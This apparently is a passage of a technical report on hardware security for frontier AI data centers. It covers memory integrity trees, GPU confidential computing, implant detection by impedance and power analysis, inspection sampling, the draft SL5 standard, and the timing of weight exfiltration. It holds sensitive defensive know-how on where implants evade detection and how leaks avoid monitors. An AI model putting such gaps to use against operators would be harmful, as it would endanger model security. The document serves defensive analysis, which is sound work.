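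Current server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a similar method that doesn't use version numbers. This takes no extra memory, but the encryption is deterministic, which let the TEE.fail researchers recover keys. If an interposer changes the ciphertext, the processor decrypts it into meaningless data and may keep running.

A message authentication code (MAC) corrects part of this. It is a tag like the one in AES-GCM, stored with each block:

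tag = MAC(K, address, ciphertext)

In rough outline, the optional integrity mode on some Intel Xeons gives each block of memory a 28-bit tag, stored in spare bits that the memory already has for error correction. A random change escapes detection about once in 268 million attempts. But an interposer can save a block with its tag and put both back later, and the old pair still passes the check. A passive tap can also still recognize repeated data.

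### How a tree catches a replay

Intel's early SGX processors for PCs gave each block of protected memory a counter that went up with every write. The processor used the counter in both the encryption and the authentication tag, so writing the same data to a block twice produced different ciphertext. Most of the counters were in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them along with the data, so a tree of further counters protected them. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor.

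A tree for four blocks shows how this works. Let the blocks' counters be 5, 2, 7 and 1. Above them are two more counters, one for each pair of blocks, and above those is the root. Every counter goes up by one whenever the processor writes to any block below it. If all the counters started at zero, each upper counter equals the sum of the ones beneath it:

| | Before the write | After a write to block 3 |
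|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1 to 4 | 5, 2, 7, 1 | 5, 2, 8, 1 |
| Pairs | 7, 8 | 7, 9 |
| Root, inside the processor | 15 | 16 |

Each group of counters has a tag that depends on the counter above it. For example, after the write, the tag for blocks 3 and 4 is MAC(K, 9, 8, 1), where 9 is the pair's counter.

Now an interposer returns the old copy of block 3 with its old tag. The processor checks the tag with the current counter, 8, but the tag was made with 7, so the check fails. The attacker can also restore the old counters, 7 and 1, and their tag, but that tag depends on the old pair counter, 8, and the processor now finds 9. If the attacker also restores the old pair counters and their tag, that tag depends on a root of 15. The processor's root is 16, and the attacker cannot change it from outside the chip.

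### What the tree costs

Real trees use wider groups. Suppose each 64-byte node holds eight counters and a tag, and each block of data has its own eight-byte tag. The extra memory, as a share of the data, is

1/8 + (1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …) = 1/8 + 1/7 ≈ 27%.

The first term covers the data's tags, and the rest covers the tree. A terabyte of data would need about 270 gigabytes of extra memory. Intel's early SGX design had comparable overhead. It reserved 128 megabytes, of which programs could use about 96.

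The extra bandwidth needed depends on the depth of the tree. In the worst case, the processor has to fetch a block, its tag and one node from every level. A tree over 128 megabytes has seven levels, so one read becomes nine. A tree over a terabyte has 12 levels, so one read becomes 14. Processors keep recently used nodes in their caches and can usually stop at the first cached one. This helps much less when a program accesses scattered addresses across a terabyte of memory.

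SecDDR, a proposed defense for memory modules, prevents replay without a tree by treating the memory bus more like a PCIe link. A small circuit in one of the module's chips shares a key and a counter with the processor, so old data from the bus no longer passes the check. In its designers' simulations, SecDDR ran about 19% faster on average than a design with a wide tree, and within about 1% of the speed of encryption without any replay protection. However, memory makers would have to put keys into parts that currently have none, and handle those keys in the factory as carefully as any others.

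Servers dropped the tree because of these costs. Customers who rent protected virtual machines want hundreds of gigabytes, and cloud companies are reluctant to give up a quarter of their memory to stop an attack that requires opening the server. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for processors with a stronger encryption engine.

In the meantime, AMD can issue an attestation key tied to a cloud provider, so the customer can see which provider the report comes from. Like TEE Anchor and Intel's ownership certificates, the key does not protect the memory bus inside the provider's building.

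### Memory inside the GPU package

A data-center GPU stores model weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the computing chip. More than a thousand data wires connect each stack to the GPU through a silicon interposer. These wires are microscopic and sealed inside the package, with no slot for an attacker to use. To tap them, an attacker would have to open the package and attach probes to some of the wires without breaking the expensive chip.

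HBM is also too fast to encrypt without significant overhead. According to VentureBeat, each GPU in a Blackwell GB300 rack exchanges about 8 terabytes per second with its memory, and a Rubin GPU about 22. The Blackwell figure is roughly 125 times what a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection carries in one direction. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, explains that data stays unencrypted in HBM and the GPU's cores, so confidential computing adds almost no overhead once the data is on the GPU.

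Leaving data unencrypted inside the GPU package is a reasonable compromise against most intruders but less convincing against a state, which could alter the package before delivery. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for AI systems that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. The draft calls for tamper protection around the GPU's cores and memory, because data is unencrypted there.

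### Why Blackwell still needs a protected processor

Thiergart and colleagues also object that Blackwell relies on a TEE in the main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code. In NVIDIA's scheme, the customer checks a combined report on the processor's TEE and the GPU, then sends the model's decryption key to the protected virtual machine. When the virtual machine decrypts the weights, they pass through the processor's memory on their way to the GPU. The driver, which runs in the same virtual machine, holds the session key for the link to the GPU. The strong encryption on PCIe and NVLink therefore depends partly on the much weaker encryption of the memory bus.

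NVIDIA's stated goals include preventing interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data. Nertney and Mandakolathur count this as protection against "basic physical attacks", and exclude sophisticated ones. But NVIDIA leaves encryption of the processor's memory to the processor's maker, and Intel and AMD place memory interposers out of scope. So no vendor promises to protect the processor's memory bus from interposers, and it is the one bus that researchers have already tapped.

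A GPU that controlled its own protection could receive encrypted weights and decrypt them internally. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the main processor does not need to be trusted. They warn that such hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

Newer NVIDIA platforms widen the protection, but it is unclear whether they remove this dependence on the processor. NVIDIA describes Rubin as having the first rack-scale trusted execution environment (TEE). That environment includes the Vera processors, so the processor must still be trusted. On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA also launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run models on dedicated servers in someone else's data center without trusting the provider. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that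 NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors at the same time. NVIDIA's product page does not specify whether the bare-metal mode needs a TEE in the processor, or how the processor's memory resists replay.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Even perfect encryption protects data only between the two endpoints, so a GPU with a hardware Trojan still receives the plaintext. An interposer that holds a copied device key could also pose as the device, agree on one set of keys with the host and another with the real device, and read all the traffic between them. SPDM can also require the host to prove its identity, which would make this attack harder, but that step is optional.

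An attacker who taps an encrypted PCIe link can still see when packets pass, how large they are and usually where they are going. On a training cluster, this could reveal how long each training step takes and when the system saves a copy of the model. On an encrypted memory bus, the addresses remain visible, and researchers used them to attack early SGX without breaking its integrity tree.

An interposer can also block the signal. The receiver detects missing or altered data, but it can only report an error or stop. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial-of-service attacks, such as a host that disconnects a GPU's power. Integrity checks can make sabotage easier, since one flipped bit may halt a link and interrupt a training run across thousands of GPUs.

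PCIe, NVLink and memory encryption do not cover the slow wires on the board. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs give the BMC only general health information and switch off their debugging port, so someone tapping the management bus should learn little about a customer's data from the GPU. This mode does not protect the BMC's own connections to its flash, serial console and sensors, many of which carry plaintext. Encryption also does not hide the current in power lines, which varies with the chip's calculations. Kinugawa and colleagues used this variation to read a private key from a test chip.

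## Inspection and electrical measurement of boards and chips

Data on a server's flash bus and serial console is unencrypted, so an operator who fears an implant there has to look for it. Even an implant that never alters a message takes up space, has weight and slightly changes the board's electrical behavior, and several kinds of instrument can detect these effects.

| Method | What it senses | What it needs for comparison | Time | What escapes |
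|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photography | Added, missing or different parts on the surface | A genuine board or the design files | Minutes, once the server is open | Anything under a heat sink, inside the board or inside a normal-looking part |
| X-ray and CT | Inner layers of the board, contents of parts | A genuine board or the design files | Minutes to days | Altered transistors and firmware |
| Weighing | Added mass | The weight of a genuine unit | About a minute | Anything lighter than the normal variation |
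| Impedance measurement | Changes to the wiring that supplies power | Genuine boards, or the board's own earlier reading | Seconds with a built-in sensor, perhaps hours with probes | Implants that don't affect the power wiring measured |
| Power side channel | Changes in what a chip computes | Recordings from genuine chips running the same test | Minutes | Functions that the test doesn't run |

The times for photography, weighing and probes are rough estimates.

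### Cameras, X-rays and scales

Comparing photographs would probably expose a chip in a position the design leaves empty, which is where Bloomberg's animation placed the alleged Supermicro implant. It would not expose the version Hudson proposed, a custom chip inside the package of an ordinary resistor.

X-rays can show what is inside a part or between the layers of a board. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues, 2022), a set of workshop slides, reproduces a 2018 IEEE Spectrum article about a University of Florida system that photographs both sides of a board, scans its inner layers with X-rays and uses software to compare the result with the original design. Mark Tehranipoor, who led the work, said the system "could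 have identified this part in a matter of seconds to minutes", referring to Bloomberg's alleged chip, which he had not tested.

Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that X-ray, CT and destructive analysis take hours to days per part. The estimates may differ because spotting a foreign part on a board is easier than examining the inside of a chip. Neither kind of X-ray scan replaces the destructive imaging that reveals altered logic cells. One reader of the IEEE Spectrum article pointed out that a malicious power chip with the same pins as the genuine one would pass. Another noted that someone in the engineering department could forge a design change, and the scan would then match the altered design.

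According to the article, much of the system had been available since 2014. Tehranipoor said that companies sometimes don't use such technology because nobody has shown the attack to be real.

Weighing is the quickest and crudest check. An eight-GPU server weighs more than 100 kilograms, while a chip measuring 1 by 2 millimeters weighs a few milligrams. Even on a single memory module, differences in the amount of solder would hide the chip's weight. A scale could reveal a larger device, such as a radio with a battery, so an operator could weigh every server on arrival and after every repair.

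### Measuring the power wiring with probes

Most parts on a board connect to its power delivery network, the copper, voltage regulators and capacitors that supply them with current. An instrument can send a small alternating current I into this network and measure the resulting voltage V. The ratio is the impedance at that frequency:

Z(f) = V(f) / I(f).

An added chip contributes a little resistance, inductance and capacitance of its own, which shifts the curve of Z at some frequencies.

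*PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured this curve from 300 kHz to 3 GHz on unpowered boards, using probes that cost about $20 each and a much more expensive analyzer. It compared boards by the Fréchet distance between their curves, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other without either turning back. A board fails if its distance from the genuine boards exceeds a threshold, such as the average distance between genuine boards plus three standard deviations.

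The researchers tested 76 boards of seven designs:

| Design | Boards | Difference to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom test board | 4 | Implants that jumpers connect or disconnect | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Due | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Three added implants | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | A recycled main chip | All detected, no false alarms |
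| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | A recycled main chip | Errors with a single threshold |
| MSI computer motherboard | 4 from one production line, 3 from another | A different transistor | All detected, no false alarms |
| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | 13 genuine, 26 from other makers | Copies of the same design | All detected, no false alarms |

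These results are less conclusive than they look. The researchers knew which boards were altered, and a perfect score meant only that the distances for genuine and altered boards did not overlap. None of the four genuine motherboards caused a false alarm, but four are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 50%, all four would pass about 6% of the time.

However, the measurements also revealed two differences the researchers had not planned. The first was between the motherboards, and the team traced it to a single transistor. Swapping that transistor between the boards also swapped their curves. The second was between one maker's Arduino copies, which looked identical but came from two batches.

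The method could be convenient for expansion cards, because Zhu and colleagues could still identify the counterfeit network cards through a power pin in the motherboard's slot. A whole server board would be harder to check. The MSI motherboard had more than 30 separate supply voltages, and the researchers measured only one. Measuring n points on one supply takes (n² + n)/2 readings, so measuring five points on each of 30 supplies would take 450 readings, or nearly four hours at 30 seconds each.

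An attacker could also hide an implant next to the capacitors that steady the power supply. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues found that measuring at a single point elsewhere gave at most 52.3% accuracy, barely better than chance. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant worked better. Doubling the number of capacitors made both methods less accurate, and GPU boards have a great many capacitors because they need very steady voltages.

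The worst gap is implants that don't use the power network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a device could draw power from a data signal, but write that nobody has reported such an attack, although Hudson had demonstrated one in 2018. They also know of no documented attack with a configurable passive circuit, although Ossmann had demonstrated retroreflectors in 2014. Both kinds of implant are among those that attestation is least able to detect.

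Finding them requires a measurement of the signal wire itself. Time-domain reflectometry sends a pulse down the wire and listens for an echo from any irregularity, whose position follows from the delay:

distance = signal speed × delay / 2.

Signals travel about 15 centimeters per nanosecond on a typical board, so an echo after one nanosecond comes from 7.5 centimeters away. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2023) notes that this technique has detected implants on signal traces with high precision, but it needs custom analog circuits inside the chips. It also protects only the wires that have such circuits.

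*ScatterVerif*, an earlier method by the same group, measures how much of a test signal the power network reflects. Mosavirik and colleagues measured how much the reflections varied across 20 genuine development boards, in two groups of ten. They then cut traces, created short circuits, added a connection between layers and removed jumpers, and also measured a refurbished board. The slides compare the reflection curves but give no detection or false-alarm rates, and the listed changes do not include an added spy chip. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) applied the same idea to single chips with a portable analyzer. The method distinguished aged chips from genuine ones without running any firmware, so it might help an operator catch used parts sold as new.

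### A sensor inside the chip

*ImpedanceVerif* moves the instrument into a chip on the board, in this case an FPGA. The chip switches some of its own logic on and off at a chosen frequency to change the current it draws. A ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that slows down when the voltage falls, measures the effect. The impedance is then roughly

|Z| ≈ |ΔV / ΔI|.

A scan of 152 frequencies takes a few seconds, and the chip compares the result with an earlier scan of the same board. Differences between honest boards therefore don't matter. Two sets of scans of one untouched board on different days differed by at most 1.67 milliohms. Tampering had a larger effect:

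| Change to the board | Largest shift in impedance |
|---|---|
| Resistor added to the power supply | 52.08 milliohms |
| Surface of the chip's package polished away | 18.49 milliohms |
| Electromagnetic probe held near the chip | 13.65 milliohms |
| Eight 47-nanofarad capacitors removed | 5.95 milliohms |
| Three 470-nanofarad capacitors removed | 3.83 milliohms |

Most of these changes are preparations for extracting a key. The sensor even detected a probe that didn't touch anything. A single threshold separated all five changes from the untouched board without false alarms, but Mosavirik and colleagues chose it from the same data. They describe their work as only first steps and do not claim that it is a complete or error-free solution.

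A sensor on one power supply misses changes to another. On the test board, the chip's core and its outside connections had separate supplies, so each needed its own sensor.

If GPUs had such sensors, they could include the readings in their attestation reports, so the signatures would cover some physical evidence. The readings would be worthless if the chip itself were malicious, and a first scan taken after an implant was fitted would record the implant as normal.

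Researchers are extending the method to smaller parts. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses a sensor on a chip to verify the chiplets and silicon interposer in the same package, since they share a power network. *There's Waldo* (2025) addresses how to identify the altered component after a board fails the check.

### Recording a chip's power use

Impedance measurement would miss altered firmware on an otherwise untouched board. Monitoring a chip's power use might reveal the change, because the chip draws different amounts of current when it runs different instructions. This could help detect altered firmware in the small controllers in a GPU server whose firmware no other chip measures.

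Thummala and colleagues tested the idea on an Atmel microcontroller that encrypted short messages. They trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of the genuine firmware and used another 400 to set the alarm threshold. They then tested it on 2,000 recordings of firmware with four malicious changes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the network detected 93.2% of the tampered recordings, and at 5% it detected 97.1%. Recording took minutes and training took tens of minutes.

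All the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, although the paper describes these figures as shares of tampered devices. The test therefore did not measure how much genuine chips differ. The researchers wrote the malicious firmware themselves, but they did not train the network on any examples of it.

Testing each change separately gave very uneven results:

| Malicious change | Detected at 1% false alarms |
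|---|---|
| Extra code that runs after a certain input | 100% |
| Added delay | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in the output | 52.6% |
| Hidden command that returns a secret | 0% |

The test did not detect the hidden command because it never used that command. Thummala and colleagues included the command to demonstrate this limit, which also applies to any hardware Trojan that waits for a secret trigger.

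The network flagged all 1,000 recordings, even though the extra code was supposed to run only if the first byte of the message had one particular value, which would happen in about one of 256 random messages. Either the researchers used messages that triggered the code, or the network detected a side effect, such as the time needed to check for the trigger.

An operator would need a new model for each type of chip and each firmware version. This is probably manageable for a few kinds of spare parts, but not for every controller in a server.

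### Choosing a board to compare with

All these methods need a reference, often called a golden sample, and someone may have tampered with that too. If a factory adds the same implant to every board, the boards will all match. Kinugawa and colleagues suggest buying from several assemblers, which helps if the assemblers don't share a corrupted design or supplier.

*Parasitic Circus* (2024) studies whether a simulation based on a board's design files could supply the reference curve, which would remove the need for a golden board. The study used a 242-component board that the researchers designed. A buyer of GPU servers seldom has the design files, and a simulation would reproduce any implant already in the design.

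Genuine boards also differ from one another, because manufacturers change suppliers and production batches. Of three genuine PYNQ-Z2 boards, two had main chips from week 33 of 2020 and one had a main chip from week 21. Both week-33 boards differed more from the week-21 board than one of them did from a board with a recycled chip, so no single threshold could have accepted all three genuine boards and rejected the altered one.

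Zhu and colleagues propose training the software to recognize each batch. In the Arduino Uno test, four example boards per batch and three measuring points were enough to classify every board correctly. However, if an attacker alters an entire batch, its boards will resemble each other just as unaltered ones do. The operator therefore needs some other reason to trust a new batch, such as a detailed X-ray inspection of a few boards. The researchers also could find no visible reason why one altered Arduino Due gave a very different curve from the other four.

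### How many servers to inspect

Suppose 5 of an operator's 10,000 servers contain an implant. If inspectors choose a share s of the servers at random and never miss an implant, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − s)⁵.

If five of 10,000 servers have been tampered with, inspecting 500 at random gives about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. A 95% chance requires inspecting about 4,500 servers. At two hours per server, that would take 9,000 hours, or roughly a year for five people. If only one server has been tampered with, the chance of finding it equals the share inspected, so a 95% chance requires inspecting 9,500 servers.

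Imperfect inspection makes this worse. If each inspection of a tampered server succeeds with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − s·d)⁵.

| Chance that an inspection detects an implant | Chance of finding one with 5% inspected | Share to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 45% |
| 80% | 18% | 56% |
| 50% | 12% | 90% |
| 25% | 6% | Impossible: inspecting every server gives 76% |

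The table optimistically assumes that misses are independent. An attacker would probably use the same design in all five servers. If the method cannot detect that design, inspecting every server twice will find nothing, so using two different methods is better than repeating one.

Even a good test can produce many false alarms. If the operator checked all 10,000 servers using a test with the 93.2% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate of the microcontroller experiment, it would flag about 100 clean servers and four or five tampered ones. Inspectors would then have to examine every flagged server more closely.

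Choosing which servers to inspect by risk can save a lot of work. If four of the five tampered servers are among 1,000 that outside contractors have repaired, inspecting 500 of those 1,000 gives about a 94% chance of finding at least one tampered server, compared with 23% for 500 servers chosen from the whole cluster. The operator should still inspect some servers at random, because an attacker who knew the selection rule would avoid the servers it favors.

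Once inspectors find one implant, they know what it looks like and where it sits, so they can check the same spot on every similar board. At two minutes per server, one person could check all 10,000 in about 42 eight-hour days. Inspectors can also trace the tampered server's delivery and repair history and warn other buyers. A state that plants implants therefore has a reason to use as few as possible, and perhaps a different design for each important target.

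### Enclosures that respond to tampering

An inspection shows a server's condition only at the time it is done, and someone could open the server the next day. A tamper-responding enclosure detects intrusion continuously. Hardware security modules, which are small protected computers for storing keys, use such enclosures. Some have a mesh of fine wires around the electronics, and others sense changes in the enclosure's capacitance or the electromagnetic field inside it. If someone drills into or opens the enclosure, the module erases its keys.

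Mosavirik and colleagues object that these enclosures are very expensive and need a custom design, so they do not suit existing systems. A GPU server also gives off several kilowatts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure, and vibration from fans and pumps could set off a sensitive detector. If each of 12,500 servers had one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have more than three a day.

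The damage from a false alarm depends on what the enclosure erases. Erasing a temporary key might only interrupt a training run, but erasing a root secret in fuses, as the BadFuse attack does, would permanently destroy the chip's original identity.

A smaller enclosure around the BMC and its flash would be easier to build, since these parts produce little heat and rarely need replacing. It would block implants like Hudson's if the operator or a trusted manufacturer sealed it before an attacker had access, but it would not affect an implant already inside. Repairs are another weakness, because technicians need a way to open the enclosure without erasing everything, and anyone who can authorize that can also let an attacker in.

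## Expert assessments of the remaining risk to frontier AI clusters

Enclosures and inspections reduce the risk of hardware tampering, but nobody has measured how much remains. Measuring it directly would require opening a large sample of the world's AI servers and examining them with methods that reliably find implants. No one has published such a survey, so the available assessments rely mostly on security experts' judgment.

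### What the experts concluded, and from what

RAND, a US research institute, proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and 12 other experts.

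The experts helped RAND score 38 ways of stealing a model's weights. Each score, from 1 to 5, estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security. RAND describes the scores as a rough center of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They disagreed more about attacks by states than about attacks by criminals, and more about physical access, supply chains and side channels than about ordinary hacking, so the scores are least certain for the kinds of attack that component attestation misses.

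Experts also disagreed about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

RAND looked for real cases of each attack method. Its hardware examples include Crypto AG and an allegation that Chinese tampering gave access to servers at leading US companies. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but if it is true, the lack of publicly reported implants in AI servers is weak evidence that none exist.

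IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report with input from 21 experts, lists hardware supply-chain attacks, side channels and the removal of model weights as neglected threats. IAPS says part of the problem is that responsibility for defense is spread over many vendors. The firmware list for NVIDIA's DGX B200 supports this point, since it includes eight suppliers besides NVIDIA. IAPS also expects companies to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. However, these threats could be neglected and still be unlikely.

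The bleakest assessment is by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, TIME) describes the firm's 2025 report. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote the report, spent a year on the research and visited one large data center with former US special forces members. Officials and data center operators told them about one AI data center where attackers had stolen intellectual property, and about a failed attack on a component at another site that would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded.

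These incidents would be important evidence if someone could verify them, but the account names neither company. Perrigo does not report tampered hardware in either case. OpenAI said the report's claims about its security appeared outdated. A visit to one data center cannot establish that all of them are vulnerable, though it may show which weaknesses to look for elsewhere.

### The attacker that SL5 assumes

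IAPS noted that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to write one for RAND's highest security level, SL5. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and government specialists. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues dates from March 2026. Its document details page (SL5 Task Force, 2026) suggests that it was updated on June 4 but is still version 0.1.

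Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public research. The attacker has years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft does not derive these figures from data, so they are best understood as a design target, like the strongest earthquake a bridge has to withstand.

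Spread across 1,000 people over four years, $1 billion is $250,000 per person per year, most of which might go on salaries. Much of the attacker's strength therefore has to come from existing tools and access. RAND similarly notes that a state that has already developed an attack can reuse it for far less than the original cost.

The draft is mainly for a company whose models do most of its AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep the model on a network disconnected from the internet. The draft is less suited to a model that serves millions of customers. At least one contributor, the head of Tinfoil, has a commercial interest in strict requirements because Tinfoil sells confidential AI services.

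### What the draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated section of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Each enclave must be in a single building and may run only code that the company has tested and signed.

| Requirement | What it should stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap: no outside network connections | Remote control of implants, and theft over the internet | Implants with their own radio, data that people carry out, sabotage |
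| Hardware limit on data leaving an enclave | Theft of the full weights, even if nobody notices the attempt | Theft of keys and passwords |
| Racks shielded to 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz | Radio leaks, and beams aimed at retroreflectors | Signals along cables, other frequencies, racks with open doors |
| Tamper protection for GPUs and other AI accelerators | Probing of cores and memory that hold unencrypted data | Changes made before the protection is in place, and tampering with BMCs and other parts |
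| Tests on a sample of accelerators | Security features that do not work | Hardware Trojans with a secret trigger, and accelerators outside the sample |
| Physical inspection of critical hardware | Added or altered parts that instruments can detect | Implants that the chosen instruments miss |

An air gap provides incomplete protection. RAND cites a security company's count of 17 malware families that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks find unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year. An implant could wait for such a connection, but it would need a way to detect it.

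The shielding is very effective against retroreflectors, because it weakens both the beam and the reflection. At 100 decibels, the loss is a factor of 10¹⁰ each way, or 10²⁰ in total. To repeat the 2026 Ethernet experiment through this shield, an attacker would need to raise the beam from 20 milliwatts to

0.02 W × 10²⁰ = 2 × 10¹⁸ W,

which is more than ten times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

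A powered transmitter inside the rack has an easier task, since its signal crosses the shield only once. With simple antennas and no other obstacles, the power that arrives at distance R is

P_received = P_sent × (λ / 4πR)² / 10¹⁰.

For a 1-watt transmitter at 1 GHz and a receiver 10 meters away, the received signal is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. That is about 140 times the thermal noise in a 1 kHz band for an ideal receiver, and in theory enough to carry 1 kilobit per second. The draft also calls for shielding around the whole secure area, which would weaken the signal further. A radio monitor inside the rack should easily detect a 1-watt transmitter, so operators need monitoring as well as shielding.

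Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of tamper protection to each company. They also ask chipmakers to protect their own design and manufacturing, because someone who alters a chip during either stage can bypass every other safeguard. They are too confident when they call a key that the manufacturer burns into the chip the chip's "unforgeable identity", because researchers have extracted the secret behind such an identity from an AMD processor.

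The sample tests check that an accelerator keeps its host out of protected memory, produces valid attestation and rejects unsigned firmware. A chip with a dormant Trojan would pass all of them. The draft separately requires physical inspection, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. It refers to general NIST guidance for the details, and does not specify what share of servers to inspect or how many implants an inspection may miss. If only a few servers in a cluster had been tampered with, a small sample would probably miss them all.

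### What the draft calls unresolved

Thiergart and colleagues highlight three open questions: whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, and whether long-distance links between enclaves can withstand attacks by a state. If the links are not secure enough, companies would have to carry large files between sites on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

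According to an appendix, accelerators with the required features may not be available in time. The appendix also leaves open how much shielding a rack needs, how low to set the limit on outbound data, how to separate the power and cooling systems that several secure areas share, and whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings.

None of these questions covers whether inspectors can find an implant, and the appendix's supply-chain questions are all about screening data. This omission is notable because the published tests of inspection methods used a few small boards and chips, and none used a complete GPU server.

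### The four steps of a theft

An attacker who wants to steal data with an implant has to put it in place, reach useful data, get that data out and avoid discovery for long enough. If each probability assumes success in the earlier steps, then

P(theft) = P(place) × P(reach) × P(get out) × P(stay hidden).

If each step has a 50% chance of success, the operation succeeds about 6% of the time. Ten independent attempts would have about a 48% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because an operator who found one implant would search for others. These percentages are only illustrative, but because the probabilities multiply, a defender can halve the risk by halving whichever one is easiest to reduce.

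An attacker can place the implant at a factory, during shipment or during a repair. The draft requires at least two fully vetted people to be in the secure area at all times, and one such person to escort every visiting technician. This makes it harder to add an implant during a repair, but does nothing to stop one from arriving inside a new server or spare part.

**Reaching useful data.** An implant can read only the signals it touches. On an encrypted PCIe link it collects ciphertext, and on a fan controller's wires it may learn only the temperature. The draft calls for data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, which would make the processor's memory bus a much less useful target. Until accelerators that support this are on sale, an interposer on that bus is one of the implants better placed to read useful data.

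IAPS names three routes for getting the data out: the main network, the management network and covert channels such as a hidden radio. An implant without its own radio needs access to one of the networks, so it may depend on malicious software elsewhere in the machine. A person can also collect the implant later, in which case the limit on network traffic does not help and the operator has to rely on searching people and equipment as they leave.

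Every transmission gives a monitor a chance to detect the implant, so a device that stores what it collects and transmits for a second each month is much harder to detect than one that transmits continuously. The implant also lasts only until someone replaces the part, which a technician could do in an ordinary repair without knowing the implant was there.

### How long a leak takes

The time needed to send data out is

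time = number of bits / bits per second.

A 2-terabyte model has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so sending it at 10 megabits per second takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. Sending a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a second, even at 1 kilobit per second.

The attacker may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND warns that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well, and such a copy would be a quarter of the size of a model stored at 16 bits per weight. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for each word, and RAND thinks even a quarter of such a model's weights might give an attacker dangerous capabilities. Together, the two reductions would leave 125 gigabytes.

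| What leaves | 1 kbit/s | 100 kbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 2 TB | 507 years | 5 years | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| 4-bit copy, 500 GB | 127 years | 15 months | 4.6 days | 67 minutes |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, 125 GB | 32 years | 116 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 256-bit key | 0.26 seconds | 2.6 milliseconds | 26 microseconds | 0.26 microseconds |

A strict limit on outbound data therefore protects weights very well. In one of RAND's examples, a server may send out only 400 kilobytes per hour, so even the 125-gigabyte version would take about 36 years to transfer. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. Unlike an idea for a better training method, a terabyte of numbers is too much for an employee to memorize.

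The limit is harder to apply to a model that serves customers. A model that produces a million tokens (pieces of words) per second, at 4 bytes each, has a normal output of 32 megabits per second, and the operator cannot set the limit any lower. An implant that secretly used a tenth of this capacity could send out 125 gigabytes in under four days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others expecting them to be ineffective and to severely disrupt legitimate work.

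A key is so small that no practical limit on data transfer can stop it from leaking. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, but that a key that decrypts them could leak this way. To use the key, an attacker must also obtain the encrypted weights, for example by copying a drive in transit between buildings, or have somewhere to log in with it. Both are difficult in an air-gapped cluster. Operators can make a stolen key less useful by changing keys often and guarding encrypted copies of the weights almost as carefully as the originals.

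### Sabotage needs fewer steps

A saboteur does not have to get any data out, so one of the four steps disappears:

P(sabotage) = P(place) × P(reach something that matters) × P(stay hidden until triggered).

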